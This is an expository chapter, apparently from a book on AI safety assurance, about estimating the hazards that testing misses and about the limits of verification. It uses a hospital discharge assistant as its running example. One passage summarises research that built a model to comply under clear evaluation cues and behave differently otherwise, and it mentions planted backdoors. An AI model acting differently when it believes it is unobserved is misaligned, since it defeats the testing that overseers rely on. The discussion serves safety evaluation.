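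To count the fish in a lake, a biologist catches some, tags them and puts them back. If half of the fish in a second catch have tags, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method is *capture–recapture*. For hazards, the first team's list takes the place of the tagged fish and the second team's list takes the place of the second catch. Say the teams find N₁ and N₂ hazards, with N₁₂ on both lists. The first team has then found about N₁₂/N₂ of all hazards, and dividing N₁ by this fraction gives the estimated total:

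N = N₁ × N₂ / N₁₂

Suppose one team lists 24 hazards for the discharge assistant and another lists 20, with 12 in common. The estimated total is 24 × 20 / 12 = 40. The two lists together contain 32 different hazards, so about eight are missing from both. Multiplying the 12 hazards that only the first team found by the 8 that only the second team found, then dividing by the 12 in common, also gives 8.

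Most of the method's problems come from the formula's assumption that a hazard on the first team's list is no more likely than any other hazard to be on the second team's list.

### Two contractors and one requirement

Caseley, Guerra and Froome (2006), in *Measuring Hazard Identification*, tried the method on a real project. Britain's Ministry of Defence had two contractors compete to provide a piece of equipment for a land vehicle. Each produced its own design to meet the same requirement and analysed that design's hazards under the same safety standard. Both used HAZOP (the method with guide words), checklists and their experience of similar projects. An independent safety auditor compared the two lists of hazards midway through the competitive phase. A second auditor, who hadn't seen the first one's results, compared them again at the end.

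| | Contractor 1 | Contractor 2 | On both lists | Found in total | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midway | 46 | 40 | 22 | 64 | 83.6 |
| Midway, without optional features | 45 | 33 | 22 | 56 | 67.5 |
| End | 40 | 41 | 35 | 46 | 46.9 |

Midway, the formula gave an estimate of about 20 hazards that neither contractor had found. Excluding entries for optional features that the customer later dropped reduces the estimate to between 11 and 12. By the end, the estimate was less than one, and each contractor alone had found 85 to 88 per cent of the estimated total.

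These numbers depend on how the auditors matched the hazards. Some pairs differed only in wording. Matching "exposure to excessive noise" with "high audible noise level" took more judgement, because the second could also mean that the noise gives away a position to an enemy. One contractor had separate entries for a stressful working environment, inadequate training and inadequate manuals, while the other had only "human error". Other hazards had no match, such as excessive vibration, which only the first contractor listed, and inadequate ventilation, which only the second listed.

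A stricter auditor could have changed the result. If the final comparison had produced 30 matches instead of 35, the estimated total would have been 54.7 hazards, with 51 found and almost four missing. Caseley and colleagues think the improvement between the two comparisons may show that the analyses had matured. The first contractor's list lost five entries and the second's gained eight, which fits that explanation. But a different auditor did the matching each time, so part of the rise from 22 matches to 35 could be due to the change of auditor.

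The designs also differed, and a hazard that exists in only one design can't be on both lists. The formula still counts its absence from the other list as an oversight, which makes the estimate too high. Caseley and colleagues attribute some of the midway gap to these design differences. Even so, the ministry told the winning contractor about some hazards that the contractor might have overlooked.

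The contractors often disagreed about the severity of hazards they had both listed. Their ratings matched for 23 of these 35 hazards, were one step apart for seven, and were two steps apart for three. For the remaining two, one contractor rated the hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Most of the differences had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials than the other.

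Caseley and colleagues summarise experiments that Suokas published in 1985. Suokas pooled the hazards found by everyone in an experiment and measured the share that a single analyst or team had found. This measure leaves out any hazard that everyone missed, so it makes the analysis look more complete than a capture–recapture estimate would. With HAZOP the share reached 100 per cent in only one of three experiments, and it fell as low as 50 per cent when he also counted the deviations and permanent pitfalls behind the hazards. HAZOP found 89 per cent of the hazards it was designed to look for, and 71 per cent of those in accident reports. In one case the most experienced practitioner found the fewest hazards. In another, the analysts missed more than 40 per cent of the hazards in one subsystem.

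### Easy hazards and shared sources

Some hazards are much easier to find than others. Suppose the assistant has 100 hazards, of which 50 are easy and 50 are hard. Each of two teams finds 90 per cent of the easy ones and 10 per cent of the hard ones, so each list has 45 + 5 = 50 entries. Even if the teams never speak to each other, about 41 hazards will be on both lists, nearly all of them easy. The estimated total is

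50 × 50 / 41 ≈ 61

The teams have found 59 hazards between them, so they would conclude that they had missed two. They have actually missed 41.

The share of faults that a language model finds can vary widely by type of fault. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), from a company that sells a code scanner, measured how many of the scanner's findings Claude Opus 4.6 also found. The model found all of them for ten of the 17 types of fault and none for four. The scanner's own list may contain mistakes, but if these figures are roughly right, two runs of the model would agree closely on the ten types and both miss the four.

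The security tests in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* show that repeated runs can make the number of missed faults look too small. The best configuration found only 160 of the 265 known faults in its two runs. Every configuration's two runs overlapped by at least 35 per cent, so the capture–recapture formula can't give a total above 208 for any of them.

Teams also find the same hazards when they use the same sources, which lowers the estimate. Say there are 60 hazards, and both teams ask the same language model, which suggests the same 20. Each team then finds half of the other 40 by itself, with ten in common. Each list has 40 entries and 30 are on both, so the estimate is 40 × 40 / 30 ≈ 53. The lists contain 50 different hazards, so the teams would think they had missed about three, when they had actually missed ten. If they had recorded where each entry came from, they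 could set aside the model's 20 suggestions and apply the formula to the rest. This gives 20 × 20 / 10 = 40, which is the correct number of hazards that the model didn't suggest. A shared checklist has the same effect. The two defence contractors shared at least a standard and a method, so their final estimate of less than one missing hazard is probably too low.

The formula can also overestimate the total. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment that counted links between mathematical statements by searching for labels and for names. Someone who cites a statement by its label doesn't need to name it too, so the two searches tended to find different links, and the formula gave too high a total. Hazard analysis methods that look in different places could have the same effect. For the STPA and FMEA lists that Sulaman and colleagues compared,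 the formula gives an estimate of eight hazards missing from both. If each method is better at finding hazards the other misses, the true number could be smaller.

Analysts can't tell from the two lists which of these errors has occurred. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, notes that the estimated total always depends on an assumption that the data cannot test. With three lists, analysts can allow for pairs of teams that tend to find the same hazards, but they still have to assume something about all three together. Theodoro used the method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from all of several incomplete logs. In one simulation, each log was slightly more likely to miss actions that were hard to see elsewhere. The 95 per cent intervals then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, though they were barely wider than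 before.

An estimate of 20 missing hazards gives the hospital good reason to keep looking, once someone has checked which hazards match across the two teams' lists. But an estimate of one is a much weaker reason to stop, because two teams that overlook the same hazards would also produce that estimate.

### Types seen once

The second method needs only one source of data, a log in which each entry is a fault and someone has sorted the faults into types. *Missing mass* is the probability that the next fault will be of a type not yet in the log. The *Good–Turing estimate*, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is

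missing mass ≈ f₁ / n

where n is the number of entries and f₁ is the number of types that appear exactly once.

Suppose the hospital has logged 2,000 faults in the assistant's drafts. They fall into 120 types, of which 60 appear once and 20 appear twice. The estimated missing mass is 60/2,000, or 3 per cent. The estimate uses the types seen once because each of those 60 faults would have been of a new type even if it had been logged last. The next fault should therefore be of a new type about 3 per cent of the time.

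The 3 per cent is a share of faults, not of patients. If one discharge in 50 has a fault, a new type of fault will turn up about once in 1,700 discharges, or roughly once a month at 50 discharges a day.

The estimate is quite accurate if the entries are independent and conditions stay the same. Rajaraman, Thangaraj and Suresh (2017), in *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation*, show that its average squared error is about

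(2f₂/n + (f₁/n)(1 − f₁/n)) / n

where f₂ is the number of types seen twice. For the hospital's log this gives a typical error of about half a percentage point. Guarantees that hold for every possible distribution are much weaker. One of them, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses in its analysis of factual errors, puts the true value within about 11 points of the estimate with 95 per cent confidence. The hospital could then be sure only that its missing mass is below about 14 per cent.

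*An Upper Bound on the Probability* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using the same fraction to decide when to release software, as an upper bound on the probability that a user will meet a defect nobody saw in testing. The bound holds only on average. In the paper's simulation with 20 equally common defects and 50 user encounters, the average estimate was 8.1 per cent and the average true value was 7.7 per cent. But the estimate was too low in 43 per cent of the samples, so a developer who needs a safe limit has to add a margin.

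The log must record every encounter with a defect, but people often report a defect only once, however many users it affects. If ward staff report a problem once and then work around it, most types will appear only once in the log, and the estimate of the missing mass will be far too high. An automatic log avoids this, but it contains only faults that a program can detect.

### How many types remain

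The missing mass doesn't show how many types are missing, since 3 per cent could be one fairly common type or a thousand very rare ones. *Chao's lower bound* estimates the smallest number that fits the data:

number of missing types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂)

For the hospital this is 60²/(2 × 20) = 90, so there are at least 210 types in all.

Chao's formula can be derived by assuming that every type turns up λ times on average in a log of this length. By the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent rare events, the numbers of types seen zero times, once and twice are then in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice therefore gives the number unseen. If some types are more common than others, the number unseen is larger than this on average, so the result is a lower bound. Random variation can still push it above the true number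 in a particular log.

The hospital's list therefore covers about 97 per cent of the faults that occur but at most about 57 per cent of the fault types. The 90 missing types together account for 3 per cent of faults, an average of one fault in 3,000 for each type. The hospital would need to log faults for a very long time to find most of them by waiting.

Another clue is how fast the list grows as the log gets longer. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) proposes that the number of named failure types in language models grows only logarithmically with the number of failures observed, so each tenfold increase in failures adds the same number of types. Such slow growth would make class-level completeness more achievable, but the evidence so far comes from the sizes of a few finished catalogues, and nobody has yet measured the growth within a single application. The hospital could measure it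 in its own log by counting the types in the first 500 faults, the first 1,000 and so on.

### Experience from fuzzing

The best evidence on these estimators comes from *fuzzing*, in which a program feeds many automatically generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as an animal and each path it takes through the code as a species. In one example, a fuzzer called AFL tested software that reads image files. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, it had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once and 70 twice. The missing mass was about 7 in a million, and Chao's formula estimated that AFL had found 77.6 per cent of the paths. After 24 hours, the missing mass was below one in a million and the estimated share was 98 per cent.

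AFL had found no crashes. An input that crashes the program in a new way would count as a new species, so the probability of an unseen crash can't exceed the missing mass for all paths. The hospital could do the same by logging every kind of case the assistant handles, including those where nothing goes wrong. A harm that occurs only in new kinds of case can't be more common than those cases.

The same example shows how far off Chao's formula can be. Applied to the 12-hour figures, it gives a total of about 6,370 paths. After a week and 973 million inputs, the fuzzer had found only 5,392, and the new estimate was 5,408. The first estimate, which was supposed to be a lower bound, was therefore probably almost 1,000 too high. Böhme also notes that every such claim is limited to inputs the fuzzer can generate, however long it runs.

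When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer AFL keeps it and makes variations of it, so its inputs aren't independent and the chance of finding a particular error rises as the search goes on. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for purely random inputs substantially underestimate the remaining risk in such a search. An engineer who stopped when the estimate looked acceptable might have needed to search many times longer.

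The Good–Turing estimate can also be too high. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) shows this with an invented program. For 99 runs the program stays in familiar code, but the 100th run enters a new region and reaches more than 1,000 pieces of code for the first time. The number of pieces seen in only one run jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 runs gives 10.2, but a probability can't exceed 1. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece. There are three, so the estimate is 3 per cent. On eight real programs, this version's median error was one fifth of the usual version's.

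The hospital would need the same correction if one badly garbled record produced 15 new types of fault at once. The team should then count the discharges with at least one type of fault found in no other discharge, and divide by the total number of discharges.

For searches that learn as they go, the correction reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Lee and Böhme's version was still too high by a factor of about 30 on average, while an older estimator was too low by a factor of more than 2,000.

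Researchers seldom know how many paths a large program really has, so they can't easily check the estimates. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, plan to generate artificial programs whose number of paths is known. For real programs they suggest a consistency test: the estimated total should hardly change whether a researcher groups the inputs into periods of 15 minutes or of an hour. The hospital could likewise compare estimates from its daily and weekly records. If the two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, but agreement wouldn't prove that either is right.

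### What counts as a type

The hospital's figures also depend on how it sorts the faults. If all wrong doses count as one type, that type soon appears hundreds of times and adds nothing to the missing mass. If each combination of drug, ward and cause counts as a separate type, nearly every fault will be the first of its kind. The same log could therefore give a missing mass close to zero or close to 100 per cent.

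Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this effect with real data. They are interested in situations, or states, that a model has rarely met, as well as those it has never met. They choose a threshold τ and add up the probabilities of all states that occur fewer than τ times in the data:

Bₙ(τ) = sum of P(x) over all states x with Nₙ(x) < τ

Here P(x) is the probability of state x and Nₙ(x) is the number of times it occurs among n observations. With τ = 1, this is the ordinary missing mass.

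One dataset contains 1,533 five-second windows of recordings from motion sensors that two people wore during activities such as walking. When the activity alone defined the state, there were 14 states, with an average of 110 windows each. Adding the tilt of the sensor raised the number of states to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78, with an average of 20 windows each. The blind-spot mass rose with each refinement, so the data seemed to cover less of real life even though the recordings were the same.

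They found that about 95 per cent of the probability lies in states with fewer than five observations. This held in records of 275 hospital admissions, where the state was the first four digits of the main diagnosis code, and in a second set of motion data with finer divisions of tilt and intensity. They conclude that poor coverage of rare states is a general property of machine learning in use.

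The hospital figure is mostly a result of the small sample. Ninety-five per cent of the 275 admissions is 261, which leaves 14 for all the diagnoses that occurred at least five times, so there can have been only one or two such diagnoses. A hospital with 50 discharges a day would collect this much data in less than a week, and after a year many more diagnoses would have occurred at least five times.

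For the motion data, the figure depends on the choice of states. The set has 1,674 windows and 12 activities, about 140 windows per activity, so if activity alone defined the state, the result would presumably be close to zero. Pal and colleagues don't report how many divisions they used to get 94.9 per cent. Both datasets gave that figure, but the match is weak evidence of a general law because a different choice of divisions would have given a different number.

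The calculation also isn't really a Good–Turing estimate. Pal and colleagues took each state's share of the data as its probability, so any unobserved state has a probability of zero. The missing mass would then be zero for every dataset.

A model may be reliable on a diagnosis it has seen only three times if it has seen many similar ones, and the hospital analysis counts diagnoses without measuring any model's errors. As the experiment with 14, 44 and 78 states illustrates, a coverage figure means little without the definition of a state used to calculate it. For the discharge assistant, it would be sensible to count two faults as one type if the same check would catch both. The missing mass would then be the share of faults for which the hospital may have no check.

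### Deliberate searches and changed conditions

A red team doesn't produce the kind of sample these formulas need. Suppose testers have recorded 200 failures of 20 types, ten of them seen only once, which gives an estimated missing mass of 5 per cent. One tester then records 800 more failures by varying a trick that already works. The log now has 1,000 failures, still with ten types seen once, so the estimate falls to 1 per cent even though nobody has looked for other kinds of failure. If the team's rules instead forbid reporting the same type of failure twice, every type appears once and the estimate is 100 per cent. These estimates depend on how the testers search and report, so they can't be taken as the probability that a patient will meet a new fault.

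Researchers have tried a few times to estimate what AI audits miss. Theodoro cites one attempt that applied capture–recapture to a security audit by a language model, treating each of several angles of attack as a separate catch. In another, language models looked for wrong labels in a dataset, and the resulting intervals were valid but too wide to be more useful than a simple count.

Other red-teaming work reports only the failures it found. The automated system in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) has six measures of success, including the number of failures found per unit of time and how many of six preset categories they cover. None of these measures estimates how many failures remain, and finding failures in all six categories would not show whether there are others outside them.

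A tester may also stop too early. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the language model Llama-3.3-70B found 94 per cent of the faults in C programs when each file contained one, but only 46 per cent when each file contained nine. Newer models may do better. If two testers both stop after the most obvious faults, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimated total will be too low.

The hospital can use a red team to add hazards to the list and a random sample of ordinary discharges to estimate the missing mass. This estimate no longer applies once conditions change, for example when a children's ward opens or the developer replaces the model.

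Repairing common faults can raise the estimated missing mass even when patients are no more likely than before to encounter a new type of fault. Suppose the developer fixes the ten most common types, which made up 1,500 of the 2,000 entries. If nothing else changes, the estimate rises from 60/2,000 to 60/500, or from 3 to 12 per cent. The hospital can avoid this problem by dividing by discharges instead of faults. If the log covers 100,000 discharges, the rate of new types is about 6 in 10,000 both before and after the repair.

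### A small missing mass and a large risk

Good–Turing and Chao's formula ignore severity, so a misspelled street name counts as much as a fatal overdose. Suppose the average known fault in the hospital's log does one unit of harm, because most are omissions that someone notices later, while the average fault of an unseen type does 1,000 units. Out of 100 future faults, the 97 of known types would do 97 units of harm and the three of new types would do 3,000, about 97 per cent of the total.

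These figures are invented, but there is reason to expect a similar pattern in practice, because developers and clinicians usually deal first with faults that are both frequent and dangerous. The frequent faults that remain are therefore likely to be mild, while a dangerous fault can remain if it is too rare to have been noticed.

Pal and colleagues suggest multiplying each state's probability by a weight for the harm an error in that state would do. In their example, they chose the weights by hand and counted a fall five times as much as ordinary walking. This works for states that are rare but known. For a type of fault that nobody has seen, the team would have to guess the weight, because the log contains no evidence about it.

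## What cannot be proved about an AI system's safety

Tests and estimates always leave some chance of an unseen fault. A proof would be better because it covers every case, including those nobody thought of. Some writers argue that mathematics rules out such proofs for AI. The theorems they cite are correct, but most concern a much broader question than whether one particular system is safe.

### Rice's theorem

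Suppose a company sells the hospital a checker that reads the code of any program and reports, always correctly and in finite time, whether that program will ever delete a medication record. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, deletes a record if the checker reports that the program never will, and otherwise stops without deleting anything. The checker would be wrong about this program either way, so no such checker can exist.

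*Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, shows that no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given property of behaviour, as long as some programs have the property and others don't. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to AI. An AI model is a program, and "never produces a harmful output" is a property of its behaviour, so no procedure can decide for every model whether it has that property.

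The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a particular program may be easy to check. For example, a program with no instruction that can delete a record will never delete one. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) describes a checker that never makes a mistake but may answer "don't know", and a program that runs this checker on itself. The program loops forever if the checker reports that the program will stop, and otherwise stops at once. Because the checker is never wrong, it can't report that the program will stop, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the checker can prove this in a few lines, although the checker itself can't prove it.

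Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A real computer with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it receives no new input and no random numbers, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, after which it repeats itself. Running it until that point would therefore show everything it will ever do. This is possible only in principle, since 300 bits already give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

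### A rulebook for every safe program

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, proves that written rules for which programs may run can't be complete. A hospital might use such rules, adding to them over time, instead of a checker that always reaches a verdict. In the paper's setting, an AI assistant writes small programs and a gatekeeper reads each one before it runs, using one rulebook for programs to permit and another for programs to refuse.

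The theorem depends on three assumptions. The programs are written in a language that can express any computation, and they run with no limit on time or memory. The rules apply to a program's visible behaviour, not its text. Every verdict must come with finite evidence that a machine can check.

A list of all programs that break the rule "never delete a record" can be complete, because anyone can confirm a violation by running the program for the number of steps it takes to delete something. A list of all programs that obey the rule can't be complete. A program that has deleted nothing in a million steps might delete something in the next one, and although written proofs can show that many programs are safe, no system of proofs can do so for every safe program. For the rules "the output never reveals a secret" and "every request eventually gets an answer", neither list can be complete.

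Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program a few lines long. It goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs a forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody had proved when he wrote. It passed all its tests, which ran for up to a million steps.

He also shows how to find a gap in any rulebook. For a rulebook of n bits that never permits an unsafe program, he constructs a safe program of about n bits that the rulebook leaves out. The program searches for evidence that the rulebook permits it, and performs the forbidden operation only if it finds some. No such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Adding it to the rulebook as an exception would produce a longer rulebook with its own gap. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*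 (Hasan, 2026) similarly finds that any fixed verifier that makes no false claims will fail to certify some compliant cases once they are complex enough.

If every program must finish within T steps, the gatekeeper can check a program by running it in isolation for up to T steps. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a programmer can write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts.

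These results are about the worst case. Pérez-Acle also generated 2.2 million random programs, and only 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Running the programs for 8 steps missed 30 per cent of the unsafe ones among the longest, but running them for 128 steps missed none. The gatekeeper can also accept only programs of a simple form that it can prove safe, and refuse all others, including many harmless ones. The eBPF verifier, which checks extensions to an operating system, works this way.

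The discharge assistant's medication order is a list with six entries per line, not a program, and ordinary software can compare each entry with a table in a fraction of a second. The theorem would become relevant if the developer let the assistant write and run its own database scripts, but even then a time limit would remove one of the theorem's assumptions.

### Building from parts already proved safe

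Melo and colleagues argue that developers should build models from parts they have proved to have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it, rather than try to prove things about a finished model of arbitrary design. They do not conclude from Rice's theorem that safe AI is impossible.

Melo and colleagues' main example of such a property is halting, which means that a program always finishes. Each layer of a neural network does a fixed amount of arithmetic, so a finite stack of layers always finishes too. Harmlessness doesn't carry over from parts to wholes. Every multiplication inside the discharge assistant is harmless, but together they can produce an overdose. Halting makes it decidable whether a system is aligned, since someone could in principle try all 2ᴸ inputs of L bits, but Melo and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make the system aligned.

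A language model has too many possible inputs to test them all. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that sees only a model's answers may have to try essentially every input up to the permitted length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments, there are about 10⁴⁷ inputs of ten fragments, and a patient's record contains thousands of fragments.

A verifier with access to a network's internals can check whole ranges of inputs at once. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes the leading approach. The verifier starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for every later number in the network. If the final range is within safe limits, the proof covers every input in the starting ranges.

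The ranges can become much too wide. If a and b both lie between −1 and 1, then a + b and a − b each lie between −2 and 2. Adding these two ranges gives −4 to 4, but the sum is 2a, which must lie between −2 and 2. More precise methods keep track of how the quantities are related, which takes a lot of memory. Vorobyov and Ilyushin divided the work between two graphics processors and completed a proof for a network that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. Proofs of this kind typically show that slight changes to a picture won't change its category.

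Text is harder because it has no obvious equivalent of a slightly changed picture. One added word can reverse the meaning, as in "give" and "don't give". *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) obtains exact proofs for filters that screen a language model's inputs and outputs, but only for the filter's last stage, which turns a list of numbers into a verdict. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) proves a result about only one behaviour, closing quotation marks, in a model the size of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. The proof applies to a mechanism that the researchers built to replace the one the model had learned. It holds only for a stated set of inputs, and the researchers report a counterexample outside that set. Proofs about whole language models of the kind a hospital would use are still far off.

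Melo and colleagues propose a more practical approach, filtering the model's outputs. A *judge function* checks each output, and if the output fails, the system returns a standard one that is known to pass. No output that fails the check gets through, whatever the model does. This works for a model of any size, provided that it halts. If the model runs in a loop, as AI agents do, Melo and colleagues would add a counter that forces it to stop.

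For the discharge assistant, the judge could be a program that rejects any dose above the limit for the patient's kidney function, and the standard output could be a blank order with a warning. This would guarantee that no order exceeds the dose limit. But a blank order is dangerous for a patient who needs a blood thinner, so the hospital would have to make sure a clinician acts on the warning. Melo and colleagues say the main difficulty is defining the judge function.

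Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that halting solves less than it seems to. He accepts that an exhaustive search can settle the question for one fixed, finite system, though the search may take far too long. But no procedure can settle it for all finite systems, and none can determine in general whether a system that rewrites itself will still be safe after the next change. This is a serious objection to certifying an AI once and for all if it can modify itself without restriction. It matters less to the hospital, where the developer decides when to change the model and can examine each version before installing it.

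### Contexts that tests rarely sample

Since developers can't prove much about large models, they rely on tests. Most outside testers can do only *black-box* testing, in which they see only the model's inputs and outputs. In *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, Srivastava (2026) considers a model that is safe except in one context, which is rare in the tests but common in use. One example is a self-driving car tested mostly on dry roads and sold to someone in a snowy region. In the hospital, the context might be a shorthand for doses that appears in one test record in 100,000 but in one in five notes on a particular ward.

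If a context makes up a share ε of the test queries, m random tests all miss it with probability (1 − ε)ᵐ, by the same arithmetic as in the rule of three. With ε = 1/100,000 and 10,000 tests, the developer has about a 90 per cent chance of never seeing the shorthand, and a model that misreads it would then pass just as a safe model would. A 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once requires about 300,000 tests.

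Better statistics can't make up for the missing cases. Srivastava proves that, however a tester turns the results into an estimate of the risk in use, the average error for at least one of the two models is no smaller than

(δL/4)(1 − ε)ᵐ

Here δ is the share of real cases in the context, and L is the extra harm the model does there, on a scale from 0 to 1. If one in five notes uses the shorthand and the model always fails on it, δ is 0.2 and L is 1, so the error is at least 4.5 percentage points.

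If the dangerous inputs are scattered at random among all possible inputs, choosing each query based on earlier answers doesn't help. The chance of hitting one in m queries is still at most mε, or 10 per cent in this example. However, such inputs are on average as rare in use as in testing, so they do little damage. To get a context that is common in use but practically impossible for testers to find, Srivastava has to assume that someone holds a secret key for producing the dangerous inputs, as with a deliberately planted backdoor. A ward's shorthand is much easier to find, because the ward pharmacist already knows it.

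A model's behavior can also depend on whether it appears to be under test. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) trained a small language model to comply fully when its input clearly indicated an evaluation and to behave differently when the indication was less explicit. He built the model to show that this is possible, so the result isn't evidence of how often it happens by accident. Srivastava likewise constructs worst cases and doesn't claim that ordinary trained models behave this way.

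### What access to the internals adds

Srivastava also claims that a tester who can look inside the model can get around these limits. The tester uses a *probe*, a program that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether the model is in the dangerous context. Let γ be the share of dangerous cases the probe recognises, plus the share of ordinary cases it recognises, minus 1. To estimate the risk to within r, with a probability of failure of at most η, the paper requires

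m ≥ 18/(γ²r²) × ln(12/η)

samples from the tests and as many again from real use. A probe that is right 90 per cent of the time in both kinds of case has γ = 0.8. For an estimate within one percentage point and 95 per cent confidence, the formula gives about 1.5 million samples of each kind.

The claim holds only if the model's hidden state has just two values (dangerous or ordinary), the probe is better than chance, and the tester knows the probe's accuracy. Measuring that accuracy normally requires examples of the dangerous context, and a developer who has such examples has already found the hazard.

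The samples from real use are an even bigger advantage, and black-box testers in the earlier theorems don't get them. Anyone who has real cases can run the model on them and check the answers. By a standard statistical bound, checking about 18,400 random cases gives the same accuracy as the 1.5 million, without a probe. A probe could still save a pharmacist from checking the real cases.

The proof's formula for correcting the probe's errors is also wrong. If the context makes up 1 per cent of the samples and the probe is right 90 per cent of the time, the formula's estimate is only about 9 per cent of the extra harm that the model does in that context. The theorem is therefore weak evidence that looking inside a model helps testers find hazards, though doing so may well help.

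### Three different obstacles

People who say nobody can prove an AI system safe may have any of three obstacles in mind, and each needs a different remedy.

If the records have a maximum length, a finite search could determine whether the assistant ever drafts a blood thinner dose above a fixed limit. But the number of cases grows far too quickly with record length for anyone to try them all. Faster computers help a little, and proofs that cover many inputs at once could help a lot.

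If the assistant can write scripts of any kind that run for any length of time, no general procedure can determine whether a given script will ever send a patient's details outside the hospital. Faster computers don't change this, but restricting the scripts does.

Doctors may disagree about whether it is harmful to leave an uncertain diagnosis out of a discharge letter, and then there is no agreed specification of harm to check the letter against. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, makes the same point about pictures of dogs. Nobody can write down precisely which pictures show a dog, and if anyone could, there would probably be no need for a neural network. The impossibility theorems do not address this problem. Melo and colleagues assume that a judge function already exists, and Pérez-Acle describes his forbidden operation as "a specified event, not a model of harm".

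The lack of a general decision procedure seldom matters to developers in practice, because they have one system to check and can limit how long it runs. It does matter to anyone who promises a tool that certifies any model, or who lets an agent write and run unrestricted code. The number of cases to check matters to every developer who wants to know before release how a model will behave. But if a precise rule defines harm, a filter can apply it to each output as it appears, without anyone first checking every possible record.

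For the discharge assistant, the hardest part is often choosing the right rule. A filter could enforce, without exception, a precise rule such as "The dose must not exceed the limit for the latest kidney result that the software can read." The 81-year-old patient's order would still have passed, because the latest result the software could read was a month old.

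## Choosing safeguards when the list is incomplete

The dose filter is a *per-risk mitigation*, a measure designed against one identified risk. The hospital could build one for every hazard on its list, but not for hazards nobody has thought of. For those it needs *shared safeguards*, which limit many hazards at once, including some that aren't on the list.

### Five measures and one patient

Suppose the hospital is considering one per-risk measure, the filter, and four shared safeguards:

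| Measure | How it works | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dose filter | A program rejects blood thinner doses above the limit for the patient's kidneys | Errors in other drugs, or in the kidney result itself |
| Limit on orders | The assistant may not draft orders for drugs that are dangerous in small overdoses | Errors in the clinician's own orders for these drugs |
| Short first supply | The pharmacy dispenses tablets for three days, and the rest after a blood test | Harm within three days, or harm that the test doesn't detect |
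| Independent check | A pharmacist works out the dose from the original record, including scans, before seeing the draft | Errors in the record, and her own mistakes |
| Gradual rollout | One ward uses the assistant for some months before the others | Harm to patients on the first ward |

The filter would have passed the 81-year-old patient's order. The limit on orders would have left the prescription to the clinician, who might not have opened the scanned page. With a short first supply, a blood test on the third day would probably have revealed the problem six days before the bleed. The pharmacist would have seen the new kidney result. A gradual rollout wouldn't have helped this patient if she was on the first ward, but it could have kept the fault from reaching the other wards.

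None of the four shared safeguards requires anyone to have anticipated scanned pages. The short supply works just as well if the cause is unfamiliar units, a shared surname or something nobody has imagined, as long as the harm develops slowly and the test can detect it.

The choice of safeguard depends on how much of the harm comes from known types of fault and how much from new ones. In the invented example of the fault log, the known types among 100 future faults caused 97 units of harm and the new types caused 3,000. Per-risk measures that worked perfectly on every known type would remove 97 of the 3,097 units, about 3 per cent. A shared safeguard that stopped half of the known faults and half of the new ones would remove half of the harm. If new faults were no worse than known ones, the per-risk measures would remove 97 per cent of the harm and the shared safeguard would still remove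 half.

### A hundred separate measures

If the team builds 100 measures, one for each listed hazard, there are

100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950

pairs of measures that might interact. At an hour per pair, one person would need almost three years to check them, and a 101st measure would add another 100 pairs.

Suppose one measure replaces a rejected order with a blank one and a warning. Another, which the developer added after complaints about forgotten medicines, fills in blank orders from the patient's previous prescription. Each is sensible, but together they could restore the dose that the first just rejected.

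Most pairs are harmless, and the team can reduce the work by keeping measures apart. If the 100 measures fall into ten groups of ten, and no group can affect another, only 450 pairs remain. The team still has to check that the groups are separate, because measures that read the same patient record or write to the same order often aren't.

Even a single safety measure can create a new hazard. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), a technical report from the research institute SRI, gives the example of a fire suppression system, which reduces the danger from fire but requires its designers to consider what happens when it fails. Shared safeguards can also create hazards, but four of them have only six pairs to check for interactions.

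### When a specific measure is better

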